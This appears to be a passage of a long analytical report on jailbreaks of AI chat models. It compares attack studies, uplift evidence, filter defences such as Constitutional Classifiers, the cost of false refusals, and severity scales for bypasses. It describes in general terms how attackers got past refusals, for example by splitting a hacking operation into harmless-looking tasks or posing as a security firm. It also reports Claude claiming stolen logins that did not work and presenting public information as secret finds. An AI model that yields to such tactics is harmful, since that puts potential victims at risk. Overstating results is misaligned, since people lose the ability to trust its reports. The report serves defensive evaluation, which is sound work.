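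All three models faced two kinds of attack. In adaptive search, the attacking model wrote several versions of a request, a scoring model rated the replies, and the attacking model developed the most promising versions further. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model reworded the request once, using techniques like those Zeng and colleagues collected, and received no feedback. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, judged it harmful.

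| Harmful answers | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. When Franco counted only the attempts that received some reply, adaptive search worked about equally well against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Fable 5 replied to 56% of the attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%, so much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from replying less often. An outsider can't easily tell whether the model or a filter caused the silence, but either way the user doesn't get a harmful answer.

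The persuasion results are more worrying for Fable 5.1, because a single rewording worked almost as well as the search. Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests for psychological manipulation, where persuasion succeeded 46% of the time. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, such as those for ransomware. An organisation choosing between the models therefore needs to know which harms matter to it.

The comparison of Fable 5.1 with the older models is less reliable than the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, with a newer attacking model from the same Qwen family. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable attackers succeed more often, so the better attacker may explain part of the increase. Franco acknowledges this and describes the comparison as between attacker-target pairs. To separate the effect of the attacker from that of the target, someone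 would have to run the newer attacker against Fable 5.

The scoring in the search also changed. In each round, an initial scorer flagged apparent successes and the five judges reviewed only those, so they could remove false alarms but not recover successes the scorer had missed. They confirmed 60% of the flagged answers from adaptive search on Fable 5 and 94% of those on Fable 5.1, where the attacking model did its own scoring. The attacking model seems to have been the stricter scorer and may have missed more real successes, in which case Fable 5.1's rate is too low.

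Static disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play prompts, almost never worked. Franco made about 47,000 attempts of this kind against each of the older models and got 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. In 2023, Wei and colleagues got answers to about a third of their requests with a single encoding, so Anthropic has largely fixed that weakness.

Franco reports 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, but these totals are not directly comparable because Fable 5.1 faced only two of the four kinds of attack. On those two, Opus 4.8 gave 902 harmful answers, Fable 5 gave 426 and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282.

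OpenAI has also reported that a newer model can be easier to bypass. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the company adjusted both models' refusals for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A new version therefore needs testing even if the previous one did well.

### Five turns or seven hours

Two days before FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) described a test by researchers at the networking company Cisco. The researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering each conversation around the model's restrictions. The highest success rate was 88%.

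The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how long its experts need to find a bypass. Davies, who works there, reported that this typically took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. The experts eventually bypassed every system they tested. Davies mentioned work on GPT-5 as recent, so these figures probably describe models from 2025.

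The models' resistance to bypasses rose from ten minutes to seven hours, a factor of 42. Davies attributes this to engineering effort rather than to the models' greater intelligence. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This differs somewhat from Panfilov and colleagues' finding that more capable models are harder targets, though they also credited safety training for the exceptions. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to bypass than closed ones.

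The institute's five hours is the time taken to discover a bypass, while Cisco's five turns is closer to the effort of using one. An expert may spend hours trying approaches before finding one that takes only five turns to use.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Two of these tests included Fable 5. FAR.AI found no universal bypass of it in 1,500 attacks, while Franco recorded 620 harmful answers. Both results can be true because FAR.AI counted a bypass as universal only if one attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in a domain. Franco's best method succeeded on 5% of requests, which is far below that threshold but still produces hundreds of harmful answers across thousands of requests.

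| Test | Harms | Attacker | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Bombing or attack on the grid | People, under 12 hours per platform | A plan that experts found largely viable |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Weapons and cyberattacks | 1,500 assembled attacks per model | Over three quarters of requests in a domain |
| Franco | Ten broad categories | A language model, adapting its requests | Four of five judges rate an answer harmful |
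| Constantin, on Cisco | Biological weapons | Researchers, five turns | Information about such weapons |
| Davies | Biological misuse and other harms | Experts, for hours if necessary | A bypass that works throughout a harmful process |

The choice of harms tested could alone account for a large difference in results. Davies's experts needed 30 times longer for biological misuse than for other content, so the result of a test that mixes the two depends mostly on how much of each it includes. None of Franco's ten categories is devoted to chemical or biological weapons, and several cover much less dangerous subjects, such as copyright and financial advice. Franco's study is therefore weak evidence about the safeguards FAR.AI tested, which developers build for the worst cases.

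Results also depend on the kind of attack. FAR.AI assembled its attacks from known techniques, and Franco's results for static disguises suggest that Fable 5 resists such techniques very well. Cisco, the GAO and Franco all used attacks that adapted to the model's replies, and these succeeded more often. A model can therefore score well on FAR.AI's leaderboard and still be vulnerable to someone who keeps adapting their requests during a conversation.

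FAR.AI's price is also hard to compare with the institute's hours. If an expert charged $200 an hour, seven hours of work would cost $1,400, about a tenth of the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as its lower limit for the strongest models. The two organisations tested different models, so we can't conclude that an expert would cost a tenth as much as random search. But a buyer shouldn't treat $14,200 as the least that any attacker would have to spend.

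The choice of grader can change a result just as much. Franco's judges all graded the same 6,840 answers, but GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 67% of them harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20% harmful. If Franco had used a single judge, the published rates could have differed by a factor of about three depending on which company's model Franco chose. The GAO's experts considered whether a device would work, which none of these judges could do.

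The testers did not all face the same safeguards. The GAO's investigators used ordinary consumer accounts, so they had to get past whatever filters and account reviews the companies applied to those customers. Franco sent requests through a programming interface, where a developer may apply different safeguards. Companies also change filters without changing a model's name. Test results should therefore be reported with the date, the model's version and how the testers accessed it.

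### What a bypassed model can still do

All of these tests check whether the model gave an answer it should have withheld, but they mostly do not measure whether the answer was as good as the model could have made it. A bypass can make the answer worse by hiding the request in a story, translating it into an awkward form or filling the conversation with distracting text. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

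The jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when its refusals are bypassed, is hard to measure with real weapons questions because few graders know the right answers and publishing them would be dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then bypassed the refusals and counted the correct answers. In the worst case, a bypass that overcame the refusals reduced the model's accuracy by 92%.

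In May 2026, Anthropic measured how much performance its own models lost when their safeguards were bypassed, using 28 bypass techniques and five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lost 7.7% when run at maximum effort, a setting that lets it reason for longer before answering. If each model normally answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, Haiku would get about 54 right after a typical bypass and Opus about 74.

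A small loss of accuracy on each question can still matter in a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model normally gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task 60% of the time. If a bypass reduces its accuracy on each step by 7.7%, the model completes the task 27% of the time, and if the reduction is 33.1%, it does so only 1% of the time. A real attacker would do better, because people can notice mistakes and ask again, though an attacker who knew little about the subject would notice fewer of them.

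Averages over 28 techniques probably overstate how well the tax protects anyone, because an attacker will prefer a technique that leaves the model's abilities intact. Simple persuasion, for example, may reduce those abilities less than a complicated encoding does, because the model reads an ordinary request. For release decisions, the lowest tax among the techniques that work is more informative than the mean.

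The difference between Haiku and Opus also suggests that the tax is shrinking as models improve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and these two differed in reasoning effort as well as general ability. But a more capable model should be better at interpreting a distorted request while still doing the task well. Developers who rely on bypassed models performing poorly should therefore measure the tax again for each new model, as they do with refusal tests.

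### From a forbidden answer to real help

Even a correct answer may not let an attacker do anything new. It might repeat a textbook, or the attacker might fail at the practical work that follows. Uplift is what a user can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools allow. Testers need a comparison group without the model to measure it.

The GAO had no control group. This was Anthropic's most important objection, because investigators with search engines and 12 hours might also have produced a viable plan. The agency told the companies that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Cybernews writes that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but without a control group that is only an impression. FAR.AI states that its leaderboard doesn't measure how useful the output would have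 been to an attacker.

The best controlled evidence concerns biology. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues (not the group that reviewed 272 studies of jailbreaks) published a randomised trial of 153 novices. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use chat models, and the other relied on the internet.

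Four of the 77 participants with chat models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one after seeing the results.

This is evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one because very few people in either group finished. By the usual approximation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of six, and a gain of six would nearly double the completion rate.

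The individual tasks offer some evidence that the models did help. The group with chat models had a higher success rate on four of five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that chat models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to worry about.

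The trial is also weak evidence about later models or other users. The participants used models from mid-2025, and several newer generations have since replaced them. The participants were novices, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same answers, or might need them less. Because the trial took place in a laboratory with supplied equipment, it did not cover other parts of an attack, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention.

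The same caution applies to accurate answers outside a laboratory. Constantin reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in summer 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the responses "dangerously accurate". Most uplift requires accurate answers, but these people might have found the same facts elsewhere. A useful follow-up would give matched groups the same questions, let only one group use the model, and have experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them.

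Biology also differs from hacking in how much a person has to do by hand. Someone with biological instructions still has to carry them out, and Hong and colleagues found that most novices failed at this step. A model with access to software tools can carry out the hacking itself once someone gets past its safeguards. The main practical obstacle in the trial is therefore much smaller for hacking, and the trial's modest result should not reassure anyone about cyberattacks.

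### A documented espionage case

The best-known case of real misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic's monitoring detected in 2025. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, published that November, the company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to other software so that it could attack networks with little supervision.

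According to Anthropic, the group got past Claude's refusals by splitting the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless individually and by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing defences. Both methods were already well known. The company detected the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts it identified over the following ten days, and notified the organisations affected. The group had broken into a small number of its roughly 30 targets.

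Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside security researchers questioned how much of this anyone could verify. Reports of this kind normally include indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them, but Anthropic did not publish any. Critics also pointed out that the hackers had relied largely on freely available hacking tools. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, asked why attackers should get such obedient and capable help from models that often refuse or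 frustrate everyone else.

Others suspected the company's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people in order to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic gains commercially if people believe its model can do most of a skilled hacker's work, and it may gain politically if they fear such models. But Anthropic also told customers in the report that attackers had deceived Claude with a simple false story, which reflects poorly on its safeguards.

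The 80% to 90% figure describes how the hackers divided the work between people and the model. It doesn't measure how much Claude helped, because we don't know what the group would have achieved without it. State-sponsored hackers have broken into companies for decades, and this group presumably had the skill to do so without Claude. The more likely benefit is that a few people could attack more targets at once. An independent investigator would need Anthropic's logs and a comparison with the group's earlier campaigns to estimate that benefit.

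## Blocking bypasses, and what the blocking costs

Claude's training to refuse did not stop the hackers in the espionage case, but Anthropic caught them through monitoring. Developers combine several defences because each misses something. Each also uses computing power or staff time, or leads to harmless requests being refused, and much of that burden falls on users who meant no harm.

### Training the model itself

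The most direct response to a bypass is to train the model on prompts that worked, each paired with a refusal. This adds no computation when the model answers a request. But the model learns to refuse prompts that resemble the examples, and a new attack may not. In Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. More refusal training can also increase over-refusal, as it seems to have done with the early Claude model that turned down harmless role-play.

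A developer can instead train the model on what an answer may safely contain. During training, a scoring system penalises harmful detail in the answer and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so the model doesn't have to choose between answering fully and refusing. OpenAI introduced a method of this kind, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. If someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, the model can name the combinations to avoid and explain what to do after an accident, without explaining how to make the gas in quantity. The user's purpose then matters less, because the answer is fairly safe to give to anyone.

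This works badly when the useful detail is also the harmful one. A security tester who needs a working exploit gets little from a general description of the flaw. A patient attacker can also combine many answers that are each safe enough, much as the GAO's investigators assembled their plans. And if the scoring system misses a dangerous detail during training, it rewards the model for including that detail.

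### Filters made from written rules

A developer can retrain a filter without changing the chat model. Sharma and colleagues began with what they call a constitution, a list in plain language of what users may and may not get. For chemical weapons, the permitted items include explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, and the forbidden items include instructions for acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

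The researchers then turned the list into training data. They generated requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, using a model that had not been trained to refuse. Another model removed any refusals. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples, rewrote some in the style of known bypasses, and had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also added harmless requests from contractors. They trained two filters on this data, one to read the user's request and one to read the model's answer.

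After each token the model writes, the second filter estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it. But the surrounding software has to stop the answer as soon as the filter flags it. During testing, a programming error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one tester's report looked like a universal bypass until the researchers found the error.

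The permitted list keeps the filter from flagging all chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues call it essential for limiting over-refusal. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filter, which is much faster than collecting real attacks. But the filter isn't trained to recognise harms that the rules leave out.

### The results in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported bypass drew out half the detail of an unprotected model on all ten questions. The most successful testers mostly took advantage of the automated grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and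 others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter this strict is bound to stop many attacks, so the test showed that strong protection was possible, but not that a filter could provide it without refusing too many ordinary requests.

For the second version, Sharma and colleagues built the filters on a smaller model, expanded the permitted list and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a test with 10,000 machine-generated bypass prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its refusal training and 4.4% of the time with the filters added. Adding the filters raised computing costs by 23.7%.

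Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size can't measure such a small change precisely, so the result doesn't show that there was no increase. The increase was also more noticeable for questions about chemistry, which an average over all users doesn't show.

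Another comparison suggests how much each layer contributed. On a sample of the prompts that testers had written to attack the prototype, a model with no training to refuse gave harmful answers 16% of the time. Refusal training reduced this only to 14%. A filter on requests cut it to 2%, and filters on both requests and answers cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters, so these figures are probably a poor guide to ordinary attacks.

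### A week of public attacks

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to bypass the filters on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal bypass and that another's was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

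In some ways the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in ordinary use it could fix weaknesses as it noticed them. But a real attacker could take longer than a week and might have much more to gain than the $20,000 top prize.

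The 3,700 hours are everyone's combined time, so we can't tell from them how long the winner needed. But they show that a filter that blocks over 95% of a prepared set of attacks can still fail within days when many people study its responses.

### The successor of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in the earlier pair of filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the request. The researchers therefore built a filter that checks the answer and the request together. It made bypasses harder to find but needed about 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

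To reduce the computing required, they divided the work into two stages. A lightweight first check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one uses only a little extra computing and doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the internal activity that the chat model produces anyway as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run. It also tends to make different mistakes from a separate filter, so the two together catch more than either does alone. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to the second stage, where the system combines their scores:

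final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

The table compares the four versions. A bypass counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Version | Computing cost, with the earlier filters as 100% | Serious bypasses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
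| Earlier filters on requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large saving in computing is hard to dispute, but the claim about refusals is weaker. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* announces an 87% drop in refusals, based on comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But in the researchers' own comparison, the earlier filters had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions also refused less often than the final one.

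The evidence for stronger protection is also weaker than it looks. At the earlier filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version is probably better, but finding one bypass is too little evidence to be confident of that.

No tester found a universal bypass of the final version. The paid testers had not found one in the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. So when one group of testers finds no universal bypass, it may only be because a more skilled group has not yet tried.

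### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

A filter for cybersecurity needs finer distinctions than one for chemical weapons, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the filters to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Block everything |
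| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows are legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing how malicious software works | Allow, while accepting some false alarms |

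Anthropic prohibits actions that help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal or could do very great harm. The line between high-risk and low-risk dual use depends partly on other companies' products. Finding a flaw is high-risk while only Fable 5 can do it and becomes low-risk once several rivals can, so Anthropic has to keep revising the categories even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

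A filter gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

A wide margin also helps against bypasses, because a trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may only get the user answers within the margin, which do little harm. A universal bypass would also get the user answers beyond the margin. Anthropic says the Amazon finding that led to the government's June order reached only the margin, and that the filter it then trained blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

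Anthropic made the margin for biology even wider. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. In the company's own testing, the new filter sent about 85% fewer biology requests to Opus 5, the less capable model that answers blocked requests. The company says the filter still generally triggers on harmful requests but gives no rate, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from accepting more risk.

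### What a small error rate means at scale

Suppose a chat service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 530 blocked requests is harmful, even though both error rates seem low.

The main cause is the rarity of harmful requests here, not the filter's accuracy. Even with a tiny error rate, the filter would block more harmless requests than there are harmful ones. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, it could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 105,000. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for their final system, it would still block about 5,000 harmless requests.

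A wider margin means blocking many more harmless requests. If the developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests, the share of harmless requests it blocks might rise to 2%, or 200,000. The filter would then stop four more harmful requests but block 150,000 more harmless ones, or 37,500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That could be worthwhile if any of the four might lead to a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if they were requests to write an insult.

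The example counts requests, but an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tried 20 would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Harmless users are less likely to persist, and a student who gets one refusal may use another service instead.

### Who bears the cost

False alarms mostly affect people whose work resembles the harm the filter is meant to block. If all 50,000 false alarms came from chemists, nurses and security staff, who together send 2% of the requests, the filter would block a quarter of their requests and wrongly refuse no one else, while the developer would report an error rate of 0.5%. Developers should therefore publish false-alarm rates for the affected professions as well as for all traffic.

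A filter largely benefits people other than the users it blocks. If it prevents a poisoning, it protects potential victims who may never have used a chat model, while a nurse whose question about overdoses is blocked sees no benefit. People accept airport searches to protect others, so the filter may still be justified. But user complaints will systematically understate its value, and the developer's average understates the burden on some users.

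Developers pay for the computing that blocking requires and lose some customers. They can limit the harm from false alarms by sending flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, so the user gets a poorer answer instead of none. This helps users with routine questions but not researchers who need the stronger model. Fable 5 still sends requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

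### Review and vetted access

A developer could have staff review suspicious requests so that the filter doesn't have to block all of them. In the example, however, the filter flags about 50,000 requests. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks, and most of the users whose conversations that person read would have done nothing wrong. Reviewers therefore have to look for patterns, such as an account that repeatedly sets off the filter.

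Someone searching for a new bypass is likely to produce such a pattern. Testers of Anthropic's earlier filters made about 53,000 attempts for every serious bypass they found, and a customer who sent even a fraction of that many requests about nerve agents would stand out. Review is much less effective against someone who copies a finished bypass, because that person may never trigger a filter. An attacker can also spread the search over many accounts.

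Vetted access means screening the person rather than the request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. This directly addresses the problem that the text of a high-risk dual-use request can't show who is asking.

Giving vetted users fewer safeguards also creates problems. Someone may misuse their own vetted account or steal another person's, and having fewer safeguards makes an account more valuable to steal. A university laboratory can prove what it does more easily than an independent researcher or a student can. Developers often know little about their customers, as Anthropic found in June when it could not check its users' nationality. Checking users' identities properly costs money and reduces their privacy.

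### Why a defence has to face an adaptive test

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

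Most of the 12 defenses were meant to stop planted instructions, which are a different problem from bypasses. The two designed mainly to stop bypasses failed 98% and 100% of the time under the strongest attack. Four of the 12 were filters, and attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a great deal of computing power and, in the automated tests of filters, access to the filter's score after each attempt, which a commercial service would normally hide. They tested whether each defence could fail, but did not measure what resources an attacker would need or test Constitutional Classifiers. Their results are strong evidence against trusting a defence's score on a fixed list of attacks, but much weaker evidence that filters are useless. They consider filters worthwhile against unskilled attackers.

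The study also included a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the participants together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. So a developer that runs only automated tests, even adaptive ones, will probably miss bypasses that people can find.

Sharma and colleagues met part of this standard by telling their paid testers how the system was built. A good adaptive test also gives testers time to respond to what they learn, and reports how much effort their successful attempts took. The UK AI Security Institute has since bypassed the filters on deployed models too. Developers have responded by strengthening their safeguards, so the institute's experts took longer to find later bypasses.

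### Checking a fix: the ChatGPT image case

After a developer blocks a reported bypass, someone has to check whether the weakness is gone or only the reported prompt has stopped working. In June 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) described a case in which blocking the reported prompt seems not to have removed the weakness. Researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had slightly changed a popular joke prompt and got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexually explicit images.

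Mindgard had told OpenAI in May but, according to Graphic Online, received only an automated reply. The researchers believed that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added new measures to stop such requests. The researchers replied that small changes to the prompt still worked, and Mindgard produced another image after OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem.

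OpenAI says it has several layers of protection meant to keep prohibited images from reaching users, combines automated systems with human review, and also tries to block prohibited uploads. MyJoyOnline adds that the company was still monitoring the problem and introducing further measures. OpenAI's claim to have blocked the reported prompt and Mindgard's claim that variants got through can both be true. Mindgard has a commercial interest in finding such flaws, but it showed the BBC a new image.

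Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a separate, earlier flaw, reported in January, that allowed sexualised images of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed this one too, but the researchers said another method still worked.

According to Malwarebytes, a security company, OpenAI's documentation describes filters that read the text of a request and are supposed to block harmful ones. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the bypass also worked on SpaceXAI's Grok and that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content. If so, a text filter would have had little to detect. A filter that examines the finished image is better placed to catch such content, because it is visible there however the prompt was worded.

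To check this fix, a tester would first repeat the original prompt many times. The tester would need about 300 attempts, all unsuccessful, to conclude with 95% confidence that the prompt works less than 1% of the time. The tester would then try variants with the same aim but different wording, preferably written by people who don't know how the fix works. If the variants succeed where the original fails, the developer has blocked only that prompt, and the weakness remains. The tester should also try the harmless joke, because a fix that blocks every version of it has only shifted the problem to ordinary users.

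The same prompts are worth keeping to test later models, since an update can bring back an old weakness. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the newer model's safeguards have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with some additions, so Mindgard's prompts and their variants are an obvious test for Images 2.5.

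## Rating how serious a bypass is, and reporting it

A developer that learns of a bypass has to decide how urgently to respond, and the success rate is a poor guide. Suppose one technique gets a chat model to write insults 90% of the time, and another gets it to write a working exploit for a widely used email server 2% of the time. The second technique is much more dangerous. An attacker using it needs about 35 attempts for an even chance of success, and can tell which attempt worked by running the code.

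*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) divides a risk assessment into three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A test showing that a model can complete a harmful task identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, but it doesn't measure the consequences. The frequency also depends on how many people want to do harm and can get hold of the technique.

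Security teams have long ranked ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Bypasses need a similar ranking if developers can't expect to eliminate them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

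### Anthropic's draft scale

In July 2026, after its dispute with the US government over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates bypasses that help with hacking on four axes.

Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful part. Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

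The other two axes concern how soon the bypass could cause real harm. Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into an attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the technique. Anthropic separates skill in hacking, which affects capability gain, from skill in using language models, which affects ease of weaponization. A bypass could therefore be valuable to expert hackers and still be easy to use for someone who has never tried to bypass a model.

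Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the sum into a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). It intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the danger by about the same factor. If one point tripled the danger, two would make it nine times as great. But this requires a point for discoverability to multiply the danger by as much as a point for breadth, which is a strong assumption.

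A bypass with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. For all other bypasses, the level from the sum is a minimum, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It can raise the level if the technique has produced a new, critical flaw in widely deployed software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the bypass is much worse when combined with another open finding. This rule stops a developer from explaining away a high score, but the developer can still get a low level by scoring the axes low.

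Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a bypass that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass with the same output gets CJS-0.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

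The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. The framework covers only hacking. Its four components closely match Anthropic's axes. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and the scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

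Capability gain matters most and sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. For instance, an attacker can already pay a criminal service to overload a website, so a bypass that gets a model to do this no better than the service scores zero for capability gain, however easy the bypass is to use. Tom's Hardware adds that a bypass that scores zero on this measure can still be harmful. The Forum expects developers to handle such findings through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

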